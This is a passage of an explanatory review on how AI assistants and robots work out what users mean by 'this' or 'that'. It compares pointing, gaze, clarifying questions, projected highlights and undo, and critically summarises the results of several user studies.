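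Sending the model less protects privacy but can make the answer worse. If the user selects only the body of a suspicious email, the model doesn't receive the sender's address, which is often the best clue that the email is a scam.

### Regions, windows and named parts

Gemini in Chrome has a similar function, "Select from screen", which lets the user mark part of a web page with the mouse and ask about it. Google began rolling it out in June 2026, according to Mirchandani's *Gemini in Chrome can now see exactly what you're looking at* (2026). Thurrott's *Google I/O* quotes Google's examples, which are comparing two products on a page and marking the part of an image to change. Earlier in June, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a test version of Chrome let the user attach screenshots of several regions to one question.

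A screenshot of a region works well for questions about what is in it but is less useful when the agent has to act on it. If three windows are open, their close buttons may look identical, and a picture of one doesn't show the agent where to click. The program would also have to send the region's coordinates.

Some coding tools let a developer click an element of a web page and type what should change. The tool can then pass on the element's name and code, which identify it even if it looks like its neighbours. But it can still be unclear whether the developer means that one element or all elements of its kind, just as "that cup", said of a cup in a shop window, can mean either. If a page shows 20 products in identical boxes and the developer clicks one and types "make this wider", the request could be about that box or all 20.

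Other assistants read the screen without the user pointing at anything. In July, Google added an optional mode to its Mac app that lets Gemini use the screen's contents, according to *Gemini on Mac can now type what you say* (Mehrotra, 2026).

The research system in *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) passes on names instead of pictures. It can do this because it drew the scene itself, as Bolt's program did.

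| Design | What the user does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Pointer | Selects a highlighted item | The item's content, once the user asks for an action |
| Select from screen (test version) | Marks one or more regions | A screenshot of each region |
| Codex's Appshots | Presses both Command keys | A picture of the active window, and its text |
| *Just Like This* | Points while speaking | The part's name, its position and how long the user pointed at it |

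### Speaking, pointing and showing how

In *Just Like This*, the user sits at an ordinary display with a hand tracker on the desk and builds moving objects in an on-screen castle courtyard by talking. A typical request is "put a door on the gate, opening like this", said while the hand traces an arc. Linguists call this use of "like this" to refer to a way of moving manner deixis. The program fits a circle to the hand's path to estimate where the hinge is, how far the door opens and how fast. It then shows a moving preview for the user to accept or correct.

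The program first matches gestures to requests. It detects when the user starts and stops talking, treating 0.6 seconds of silence as the end. It then collects pointing data from 1.5 seconds before the speech starts to 1 second after it ends. The tracker takes ten readings a second, so a two-second request has a 4.5-second window with about 45 readings. The program turns these into an ordered list of the parts the user pointed at, with the time spent on each, and gives the list to a language model along with the user's words.

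The window is timed to the speech because the transcript arrives later, when the hand may have moved. An agent that checks the cursor's position only when it starts working on a request has the same problem.

A margin of 1.5 seconds is more than enough for the usual delay between a gesture and its word, which Donnellan and colleagues put at about 0.4 seconds. It would still miss someone who points, lowers the hand and thinks for two seconds before speaking. A wide window also picks up parts that the hand merely passed over. A short time on a part suggests that the user didn't mean it, but El Alaoui and colleagues let the language model judge this instead of setting a fixed rule. They used the same settings for everyone, so the study can't show whether a different window would work better.

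### What the twelve participants managed

El Alaoui and colleagues asked 12 people to recreate animations of a door, a flock of birds and a waving flag. The targets appeared as translucent moving shapes with no description, so participants had to find their own words. Each person did all three tasks with speech only, with speech and pointing, and with the full system, which added two-handed gestures for size and demonstrations of movement, giving 36 attempts for each version. The order varied between people, and each task had a nominal limit of three minutes.

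| | Speech only | Speech and pointing | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant said the task was finished | 47% | 69% | 89% |
| Ran out of time | 42% | 25% | 8% |
| Gave up | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Average time | 151 s | 133 s | 120 s |
| Average number of words | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Physical demand (0 to 100) | 2.9 | 18.8 | 23.3 |

The difference between 47% and 89% is fairly convincing. Ten of the 12 participants finished more tasks with the full system than with speech alone, and the other two finished the same number with both. Most of the difference came from the door task, which three participants finished with speech alone and all 12 finished with the full system. The doors included sliding, double and top-hinged ones, and tracing how a door opens may be much easier than describing it in words.

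The study was too small to settle how much pointing contributed. Adding it to speech produced eight more finished tasks out of 36, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between pointing and the full system was not significant either. In that comparison, four people improved, eight stayed the same and nobody got worse. With only four people changing, the test could not have given a p-value below 0.125.

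A finished task was one that satisfied the participant, even if the result didn't match the target. El Alaoui and colleagues separately compared the results with the targets on 14 measures, such as the type of door and the speed of the wingbeats. Eight measures recorded whether a feature matched, and the full system had the highest or joint highest score on all eight. For example, the flag waved in the right way in nine of 12 attempts with the full system and five of 12 with speech alone. But after correction for the number of tests, no measure showed a reliable difference between the versions. With so few attempts, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Participants may also have been more willing to accept a result when they had shown the system what they wanted.

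The average times and word counts follow the same pattern as the completion rates, but these differences could also be due to chance. They are also hard to interpret, because someone who gives up early uses less time and fewer words. The evidence is stronger that both versions with hand input were more physically demanding than speech alone, even in a one-hour session.

The system asked a clarifying question in about 41% of turns, and this share was almost the same in all three versions. If most of the questions had been about which part of the castle the user meant, pointing should have reduced them. So the main uncertainty was probably about how things should look and move.

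Nine participants said they would keep the full system, two chose speech with pointing and one chose speech alone. But when asked which version best matched what they meant, six put speech with pointing first and five put the full system first.

The middle column of the table is the most relevant to anyone designing an ordinary assistant, since few people need to show a computer how a door swings. But participants could use a mouse when pointing with a finger was awkward, and the records don't show which they used. The measures also don't include how often the system selected a part the participant didn't mean.

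### Adding gaze

El Alaoui and colleagues mention GazePointAR as an earlier assistant that uses gaze and pointing to work out what spoken words refer to. *IntenBot* (2026) also uses gaze and pointing, to interpret instructions to a robot. In its user study, participants touched a ring to begin a command and let go to issue it, so the system didn't need to infer which gestures were part of the command. The study covered 54 combinations of method, task and working conditions.

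Afterwards, the researchers tested different angles around the recorded gaze and finger directions, like pointing cones of different widths. For each angle, they gave a language model the objects that fell inside and a transcript of the participant's speech. The model returned up to nine possible instructions, and the researchers counted the result as correct if any of them matched the real task.

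This measure is generous. If someone asks for one of nine similar cups, a model that lists all nine is always correct. Even one extra guess made a clear difference to MIGU's score. Nine candidates make sense if the user then picks from a list, but that extra step loses some of the convenience of saying "this". The researchers also chose the angles using the same recordings they used to measure accuracy, so the system would probably do somewhat worse with new people.

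### How often the system takes the wrong thing

Google's demonstrations show that its pointer can pass something on the screen to Gemini and get a useful result. *Just Like This* shows that people finish more of certain tasks when they can use their hands as well as their voices. Neither reports how often the system takes the wrong item in ordinary use, which is what a user of Magic Pointer would most want to know. Google's two announcements include no measurements.

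Reviewers have been unenthusiastic about the laptops' software since the release. Li (2026), in *Googlebook OS review*, called it a "rough first take" after more than a week of use. Tom's Hardware found it unready in *Googlebooks from Dell, Lenovo, and HP tested*, and at the end of October Ingraham (2026), in *Everything you need to know about Googlebooks*, wrote that it "still needs a lot of work". These reviews judge the whole operating system, so we can't tell from them how often Magic Pointer selects the wrong item.

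Priday raised a related question about Google's demonstration of checking an email for signs of a scam, which would be valuable if it were reliable. Gemini could misjudge the email the user pointed at, or correctly assess a different one by mistake.

Google could roughly estimate how often the system selects the wrong thing by counting how often people cancel a selection and immediately select something next to it. This count would include some cases where people changed their minds, and would miss mistakes that nobody noticed, such as a summary of the wrong message in a long thread. A better study would ask people during their normal work what they had just meant to select, and compare their answers with what the system selected. It would also need to record how crowded the screen was, since the results with bolts on a table suggest that errors rise sharply when the candidates are close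 together.

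## Experiments on confirming the intended target

A system can avoid some wrong selections by checking its choice with the person, and people do the same with each other. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes reference in conversation as joint work. The speaker presents an expression, such as "the dog that just barked", and the listener accepts it or helps to repair it. Listeners sometimes accept by nodding or saying "yes", but more often they let the conversation continue. The account covers what the speaker refers to rather than what the words refer to, so it applies directly to finding a target.

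Speakers often pause partway through an instruction to check that the listener knows which object they mean. In one example, a speaker says "the small blue cap we talked about before?" with a rising intonation, hears "Yeah", and only then explains where to put it. This saves effort overall because the speaker can start with a short description and add to it only if the listener needs more. A vague "that" with a loose wave of the hand can work the same way, as long as the listener can ask "which one?".

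Descriptions also get shorter as people build up shared knowledge. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), people described unusual figures to a partner, at length at first and then more briefly. They kept using the short descriptions with a new partner who had silently taken part in the first conversation. They were less efficient with someone who had only overheard it, even if that person had seen the figures. The owner of a household robot that forgets every conversation would probably have to keep using long descriptions.

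### What speakers lose when they can't watch

*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) measured how much it helps a speaker to see what the listener is doing. In 28 pairs of students, a director looked at a Lego model and told a builder how to copy it. For half the pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's hands and blocks from the director. Another ten directors taped their instructions for builders who listened later. Every pair built ten models.

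| | Director sees the blocks | Blocks hidden | Taped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time per model | 90 s | 194 s | 245 s |
| Models with a mistake | 4% | 5% | 39% |

Hiding the builder's blocks from the director more than doubled the time each pair took but hardly changed the number of mistakes, because the pairs kept talking until they were satisfied. Pairs made more mistakes when the builder could not respond to the director at all. Whether the two could see each other's faces made no measurable difference. For a robot that assembles or fetches things, a gripper that is easy to watch may therefore matter more than an expressive face.

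In video of eight pairs, builders checked their understanding by holding a block just above the place where they thought it belonged, which Clark and Krych call poising. They did this in about 40% of the moments when they held their hands still. In another 21%, they held up a block for the director to inspect. They pointed with a finger only five times. The directors treated almost all of these actions as questions and often answered by changing what they were saying mid-sentence. For one of the block models, checking took up 21% of the time when the blocks were hidden from the director and only 5% when the director could see them.

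### Asking in words

A robot can ask its question aloud. Shridhar and Hsu (2018), in *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction*, built a system called INGRESS that composes a question about a particular object. It works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network writes a short description of each object that might be the target.
2. The program checks whether one of the descriptions is clearly different from the others. If so, it uses that one, as in "Do you mean this red cup?"
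3. If the objects look too similar, a second network describes where one of them is, as in "this apple on the bottom right".
4. The robot asks the question and points at the object.
5. The person says "yes", says "no", or corrects the robot, for example with "no, the cup on the left".

Eight people used INGRESS, and eight others used a simpler robot that pointed at one object after another and asked "Do you mean this object?" Each person worked through ten scenes. INGRESS needed 1.16 questions on average and the simpler robot 1.91. Everyone got the right object in the end. On a five-point scale, people gave INGRESS 4.4 for showing them what information it needed, and the simpler robot 1.6.

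The comparison is less clear than it looks from these numbers. The experimenters gave an ambiguous command, waited for the robot to choose an object, and then assigned the participant a different one as the target, so the robot always had to ask at least one question. People using the simpler robot could answer only "yes" or "no", so much of INGRESS's advantage may come from letting people give a fuller answer. Shridhar and Hsu say that INGRESS made the task 1.6 times faster, but that figure is the ratio of the numbers of questions asked, and they don't give completion times.

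The wording of the question also affected the answers. About 79% of corrections copied the question's form. After "Do you mean this apple on the bottom right?", people said things like "no, the apple on the top left". A robot can use this by asking in words it understands well.

*Asking Follow-Up Clarifications to Resolve Ambiguities in Human-Robot Conversation* (Dogan, Torre and Leite, 2022) also uses follow-up questions to resolve ambiguous requests. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a harder problem, in which the robot may be unable to see the object or even the speaker.

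The robot first explores the home and maps the objects in it. When someone speaks from behind it, the robot uses a microphone array to locate the voice, then turns around to look for a pointing arm. It scores every object on the map by how well it fits the words, the pointing direction, and the area that the Japanese demonstrative suggests. The VLM GPT-4o then looks at the five best candidates and either picks one or asks a single question.

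Oyama and colleagues tested 30 requests, each at three levels of detail. For comparison, a person stood where the robot had been and guessed the target, first without a question and then with one.

| Request | Robot, no question | Robot, one question | Person, no question | Person, with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
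| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |
| All requests | 36% | 53% | 86% | 98% |

Questions helped most when the request was only "Bring me that", but the person made much better use of them than the robot did. With this wording, a question corrected eight of the person's ten mistakes, while the robot's mistakes fell only from 26 to 19. One reason is that GPT-4o kept asking "What is the object used for?", which rarely helps to choose between two cups. Another is that the target was among the five best candidates only 47% of the time before the question. A current model might ask better questions, but the target would still need to be on the map.

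Turning toward the voice helped about as much as asking. When the person started out of view, the robot found 53% of the targets with the microphones and 32% without them. It located the voice in every trial, which may not happen in a noisy home. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that questions take time and burden the user, but they measured only success rates.

### Asking only when unsure

Robotics researchers at Brown University based their approach on Clark and Krych's finding. In *Robotic Social Feedback for Object Specification*, Wu, Han and colleagues use the term "social feedback" for the way people watch their partners and respond to them. Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, then tested whether a robot should never ask, always ask, or ask only when it is unsure. The robot asks by holding its gripper above an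 item and saying "this one?"

The robot chooses between actions by comparing their expected scores. It gains 10 points for picking the correct item and loses 12.5 for picking the wrong one, 6 for asking and 1 for waiting a moment. Suppose it thinks the left-hand cup is the target with 61% probability and the right-hand cup with 39%. Picking the left-hand cup at once is worth 0.61 × 10 − 0.39 × 12.5, or about 1.2 points. If the answer is reliable, asking and then picking the correct cup is worth 10 − 6, or 4 points, so the robot should ask. With two candidates, asking is better until the probability of one of them reaches about 73%. Under this rule, unlike MIGU's, a mistake scores worse than doing nothing.

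Sixteen people each asked a Baxter robot for items 54 times, 18 times with each policy. The table held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. Half of the people stood 1.2 m away with the items 45 cm apart, and the others stood 3.2 m away with the items 15 cm apart. At 3.2 m, the robot's model allows for pointing errors of about 48 cm, three times the gap between the items.

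| Asking when unsure, compared with | Items 45 cm apart | Items 15 cm apart |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | About the same accuracy and time | 11.1 points more accurate; 0.6 s slower, which could be chance |
| Always asking | About the same accuracy; 3.3 s faster | No reliable difference in accuracy; 1.1 s faster |

With the items close together, the averages imply that the robot chose correctly about 93% of the time when it asked if unsure and about 82% when it never asked. With the items far apart, always asking raised the time per request from roughly 5 seconds to 8 and brought no benefit. This experiment is the best evidence for selective questions, because the same people tried all three policies. Asking would look better if the times included the time people would lose by sending back a wrong item, but they stop when the robot announces its choice.

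### When the robot points back

When a robot hovers over an item and asks "this one?", it is also pointing, and the person has to interpret the gesture. Whitney and colleagues report that people could not have told which item the robot meant if the items had been less than 15 cm apart. A robot is most likely to need to ask when objects are close together, which is also when its gesture is hardest to read.

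If the robot points from a distance to confirm its guess, the person has to work out what it is pointing at, just as the robot had to do for the person. At 2 m, people's guesses can easily be off by 10 cm, which is enough to confuse two neighbouring cups. If the person wants the left-hand cup and the robot points at the right-hand one, the person might think it means the left-hand one and sincerely answer "yes". The robot would then be almost certain of the wrong cup, which is worse than not asking.

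Moving the gripper closer to the object helps, but the person's viewpoint can still cause confusion. Suppose the person's eyes are 80 cm above the table and 120 cm from a cup, measured along the table, and the gripper stops 15 cm above the table over that cup. A line from the eyes through the gripper meets the table about 28 cm behind the cup. People can judge depth and will usually allow for this, but if a second cup stands directly behind the first, the gripper could seem to be over the second one. Two cups side by side would be less of a problem. The robot could also touch the cup, if it can do so without knocking it over.

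Other researchers have worked on making the gesture itself clearer. Sauppé and Mutlu gave a humanoid robot rule-based pointing gestures, and Holladay and colleagues calculated how a robot should point so that an observer can tell neighbouring objects apart. Deichler, Wang and colleagues mention both projects in *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (2023), for which they trained a virtual character to point by imitating a person and by trial and error. In virtual reality, people were better at picking the object this character meant than the object meant by a character that had learned only from recorded movements.

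The training rewarded the character for lining up its forearm with the target. People don't point this way, but Herbort and Kunde found that observers tend to follow the line of the arm, so the reward matches how people interpret pointing. The results of *That and There* suggest that the gesture may still be too imprecise to indicate an empty place.

### Putting light on the target

Shining a light on the cup avoids the ambiguity, because the person can see which cup is lit and doesn't have to imagine a line extending from the robot's arm. The light can also mark a place, and its outline can show the robot's estimate of how much of the tray "there" covers, which a finger or gripper can't do.

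Projecting light onto a cup confirms the target only if the patch of light is smaller than the gap between the cups and nothing blocks it. The projector and the arm also have to use the same position for the cup. If the projector has slipped by a few centimetres, the light could fall on one cup while the gripper goes to the other. The light also doesn't show whether the robot is about to take the cup or put something next to it, so the robot may have to say which.

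*ProjecTA* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested projected highlights on a robot that gives tours of a university workshop. The robot points at a machine while a projector on its head casts an arrow or a halo onto it. Twenty-four people, in pairs, took one tour with the projector and another in which a screen on the robot's chest showed the same marks on a picture of the machine. They rated their unnecessary mental effort at 1.9 on average with the projector and 4.0 with the screen. Their quiz scores were similar, at 78 and 76 out of 100.

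In interviews, people said that the robot's arm sometimes pointed slightly away from the right part, and that the projected arrow or halo showed them the right one. Two of them found the pointing so imprecise that they relied on the projection alone. Interviewees also said that bright light could wash out the projection, uneven surfaces distorted it, and it sometimes shook when the robot moved its arms.

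The study is only indirect evidence about confirmation. The robot followed a script, so it never had to work out what a person wanted, and the study didn't measure how often people looked at the wrong machine. The results do suggest that people understand a highlight more easily than a robot's arm. A headset could draw the same halo without a projector, but only the wearer would see it unless the system also displayed it elsewhere.

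### Moving slowly, and correcting mistakes afterwards

A robot can also show its choice through its movements, as Clark and Krych's builders did. Deichler and colleagues note that people who are sure of their target point quickly and then stop, whereas slow pointing with some hovering suggests doubt. A robot that slows down as it nears the left-hand cup gives the person time to say "no, the other one". It only needs to understand a reply if the person objects.

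Hesitation helps only if it shows the robot's current guess. When Whitney and colleagues' robot was not allowed to ask questions, it sometimes stood still and waited for more information. People did not realise at once that it needed any, and the exchange stalled. A builder who holds a block above a particular spot, by contrast, shows the director a definite guess. The person also has to be watching, so hesitation does not help if they have turned back to the stove.

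If the robot has already taken the wrong cup, it may be able to tell from the person's reaction. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) presents a system that combines such reactions with explicit spoken complaints and information about what the robot was doing. In a study with 28 participants, it detected errors reliably across tasks and people.

Reactions are harder to interpret outside the laboratory. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), people who used a robot in everyday surroundings reacted to its successes as well as its errors. Those who had seen the robot fail expected it to fail again and showed surprise when it didn't, so a robot that treated every surprised look as a sign of error would sometimes put back the right object. People in groups gave more signals and often discussed the error aloud, which gives the robot more information. After several errors in a row, some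 people called the robot names and walked away, so a robot can't count on people to keep correcting it.

### Delay, annoyance and wrong answers

Whitney and colleagues' results suggest that the time questions take is mainly a problem when the robot asks too many. Eric Rosen, a member of the team, said in Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) that asking when the robot is certain "just takes up time". In MIGU's small trial, letting the robot ask when it was worthwhile produced slightly more successes.

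There is less evidence about whether the questions annoy people. The INGRESS ratings cover how clearly the robot communicated, not whether people minded being asked. Whitney and colleagues' participants used the robot for only one session, and people may tire of the questions after a month, even if they seem polite at first. The questions did make the robot seem more capable. Six of the 16 participants wrongly believed it understood phrases like "to the left of". That could make the robot more pleasant to use, but it could also lead people to rely on descriptions it can't follow.

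A misheard answer can do more harm than no answer. Whitney and colleagues found that their program was, on average, slightly less accurate when it always asked a question than when it asked only when unsure. They think this is because the program assumed that people's answers were correct 99% of the time, but the speech recogniser repeatedly heard "yes" as "hand".

Suppose the robot is 61% sure that the person means the left-hand cup, asks about that cup and hears "yes". If it assumes that the answers it hears are right 99% of the time, its belief rises to 99.4%. If one answer in ten is wrong or misheard, its belief should rise only to 93%. A designer could measure how often the robot mishears answers and use that rate instead of the assumed one. The robot could also keep hovering for a moment after the "yes", so that the person can still stop it.

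The most difficult errors occur when the robot is confident but wrong, because it then has no reason to ask. Designers cannot assume that a model will be uncertain whenever a person would be. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024) found that, in a collaborative dialogue task, a model's uncertainty did not mirror human uncertainty. A person might see that "that cup" could mean either of two cups when the model is already confident about one.

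Always asking didn't improve accuracy in Whitney and colleagues' study, although in principle it would catch such errors. With the items far apart, every policy was right more than 97% of the time, so there were very few errors to catch. With the items close together, the misheard answers may have cancelled out the benefit of asking.

A highlight seems more promising for catching errors the robot makes when it is confident. The robot can show it before every action, and the person has to respond only if the light is on the wrong cup. It can also appear while the arm is moving, so it adds little or no delay. How many mistakes it would catch depends on how often people look, and they may stop paying attention after a few hundred correct highlights.

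Jackson and Williams (2022) point out that asking for clarification of an immoral command can make a robot seem willing to carry it out. If a child says "throw that at the cat" and the robot asks "this one?", the child could reasonably conclude that the robot is willing to throw something and only needs to know which object. The robot should decide whether it would obey before it asks which object the person means.

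### The same choices on a screen

A computer-use agent can highlight its target more easily than a robot can, because it doesn't need a projector. If the user says "close that window" with three windows open, the agent could outline the email window and wait a second before closing it. The 1982 MIT program did much the same with ships.

van Dam (2025), in *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants*, argues that even an agent's ordinary actions give the user feedback if the user can see the pointer move and the letters appear at a comfortable pace. An agent that carries out several actions at once gives up this advantage. van Dam also wants assistants to respond on the screen and in speech at the same time, and to handle requests for repair from either side. Saying "closing the email program" would help a user who is looking elsewhere. It would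 help less with two windows of the same program, where an outline is clearer.

An outline shows which control the agent has chosen but not always what the control will do. In van Dam's example, a "Cancel" button during a purchase could close a small window or abandon the whole order. A preview of the result would show which. For "put the file there", the agent could show a faint copy of the file in its new position, which would also help confirm the location when "there" is an empty spot that is hard to describe.

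Undo lets the agent act without confirming the target first. Suppose the agent chooses the right target 90% of the time, a confirmation takes 3 seconds, and undoing a mistake takes 5. Confirming adds 3 seconds to every request, while undoing mistakes adds half a second per request on average. This assumes that the user notices every mistake and that undo restores everything. Undo would be a good choice for moving a file, but not for sending an email or pressing "Buy now".

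There is little evidence from users about any of these designs. Van Dam's evaluation measured the accuracy and speed of language models. In *Just Like This*, El Alaoui and colleagues let participants accept or correct a preview, but they compared ways of making a request, not versions with and without the preview. There are also no data on the MIT program's outlines or Magic Pointer's highlighting.

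### The strategies compared

The table rates the evidence that each strategy works for confirming a target. This evidence is often weaker than the evidence that people like the system or find it useful.

| Strategy | What it can catch | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in words | Errors the system suspects, if it can describe how the candidates differ | A turn of conversation, and sometimes a useless question | Moderate. Shridhar and Hsu staged the errors; Oyama and colleagues' robot improved from 36% to 53% |
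| Hovering and asking "this one?" when unsure | Suspected errors among items at least 15 cm apart | About 0.6 s per request with crowded items | Fairly good. Whitney and colleagues compared three policies with 16 people |
| Hovering and asking every time | In principle, confident errors as well | 1 to 3 s more than asking when unsure, and more misheard answers | Fairly good evidence against it, from the same study |
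| Pointing back from a distance | Errors between objects that are far apart | Little time, but a risk of confirming the wrong object | Indirect, from studies of how people interpret pointing |
| Light or halo on the target | Any error the person sees, including confident ones | A projector or headset, and suitable light and surfaces | Weak. Zhou and colleagues' 24 participants followed a scripted tour |
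| Slow or hovering movement | Any error the person sees in time | A slower reach | Good for people working together (Clark and Krych), weak for robots |
| Correction after a mistake | Errors the person notices and reacts to | The mistake itself, and some false alarms | Limited. One study with 28 people, and field observations of ambiguous reactions |
| Outline or preview on a screen | Wrong controls or places, including confident choices | A short pause before the action | Weak. Mostly design arguments and demonstrations |
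| Undo on a screen | Errors the user notices afterwards | Little, if the action is fully reversible | No user measurements in the work described here |
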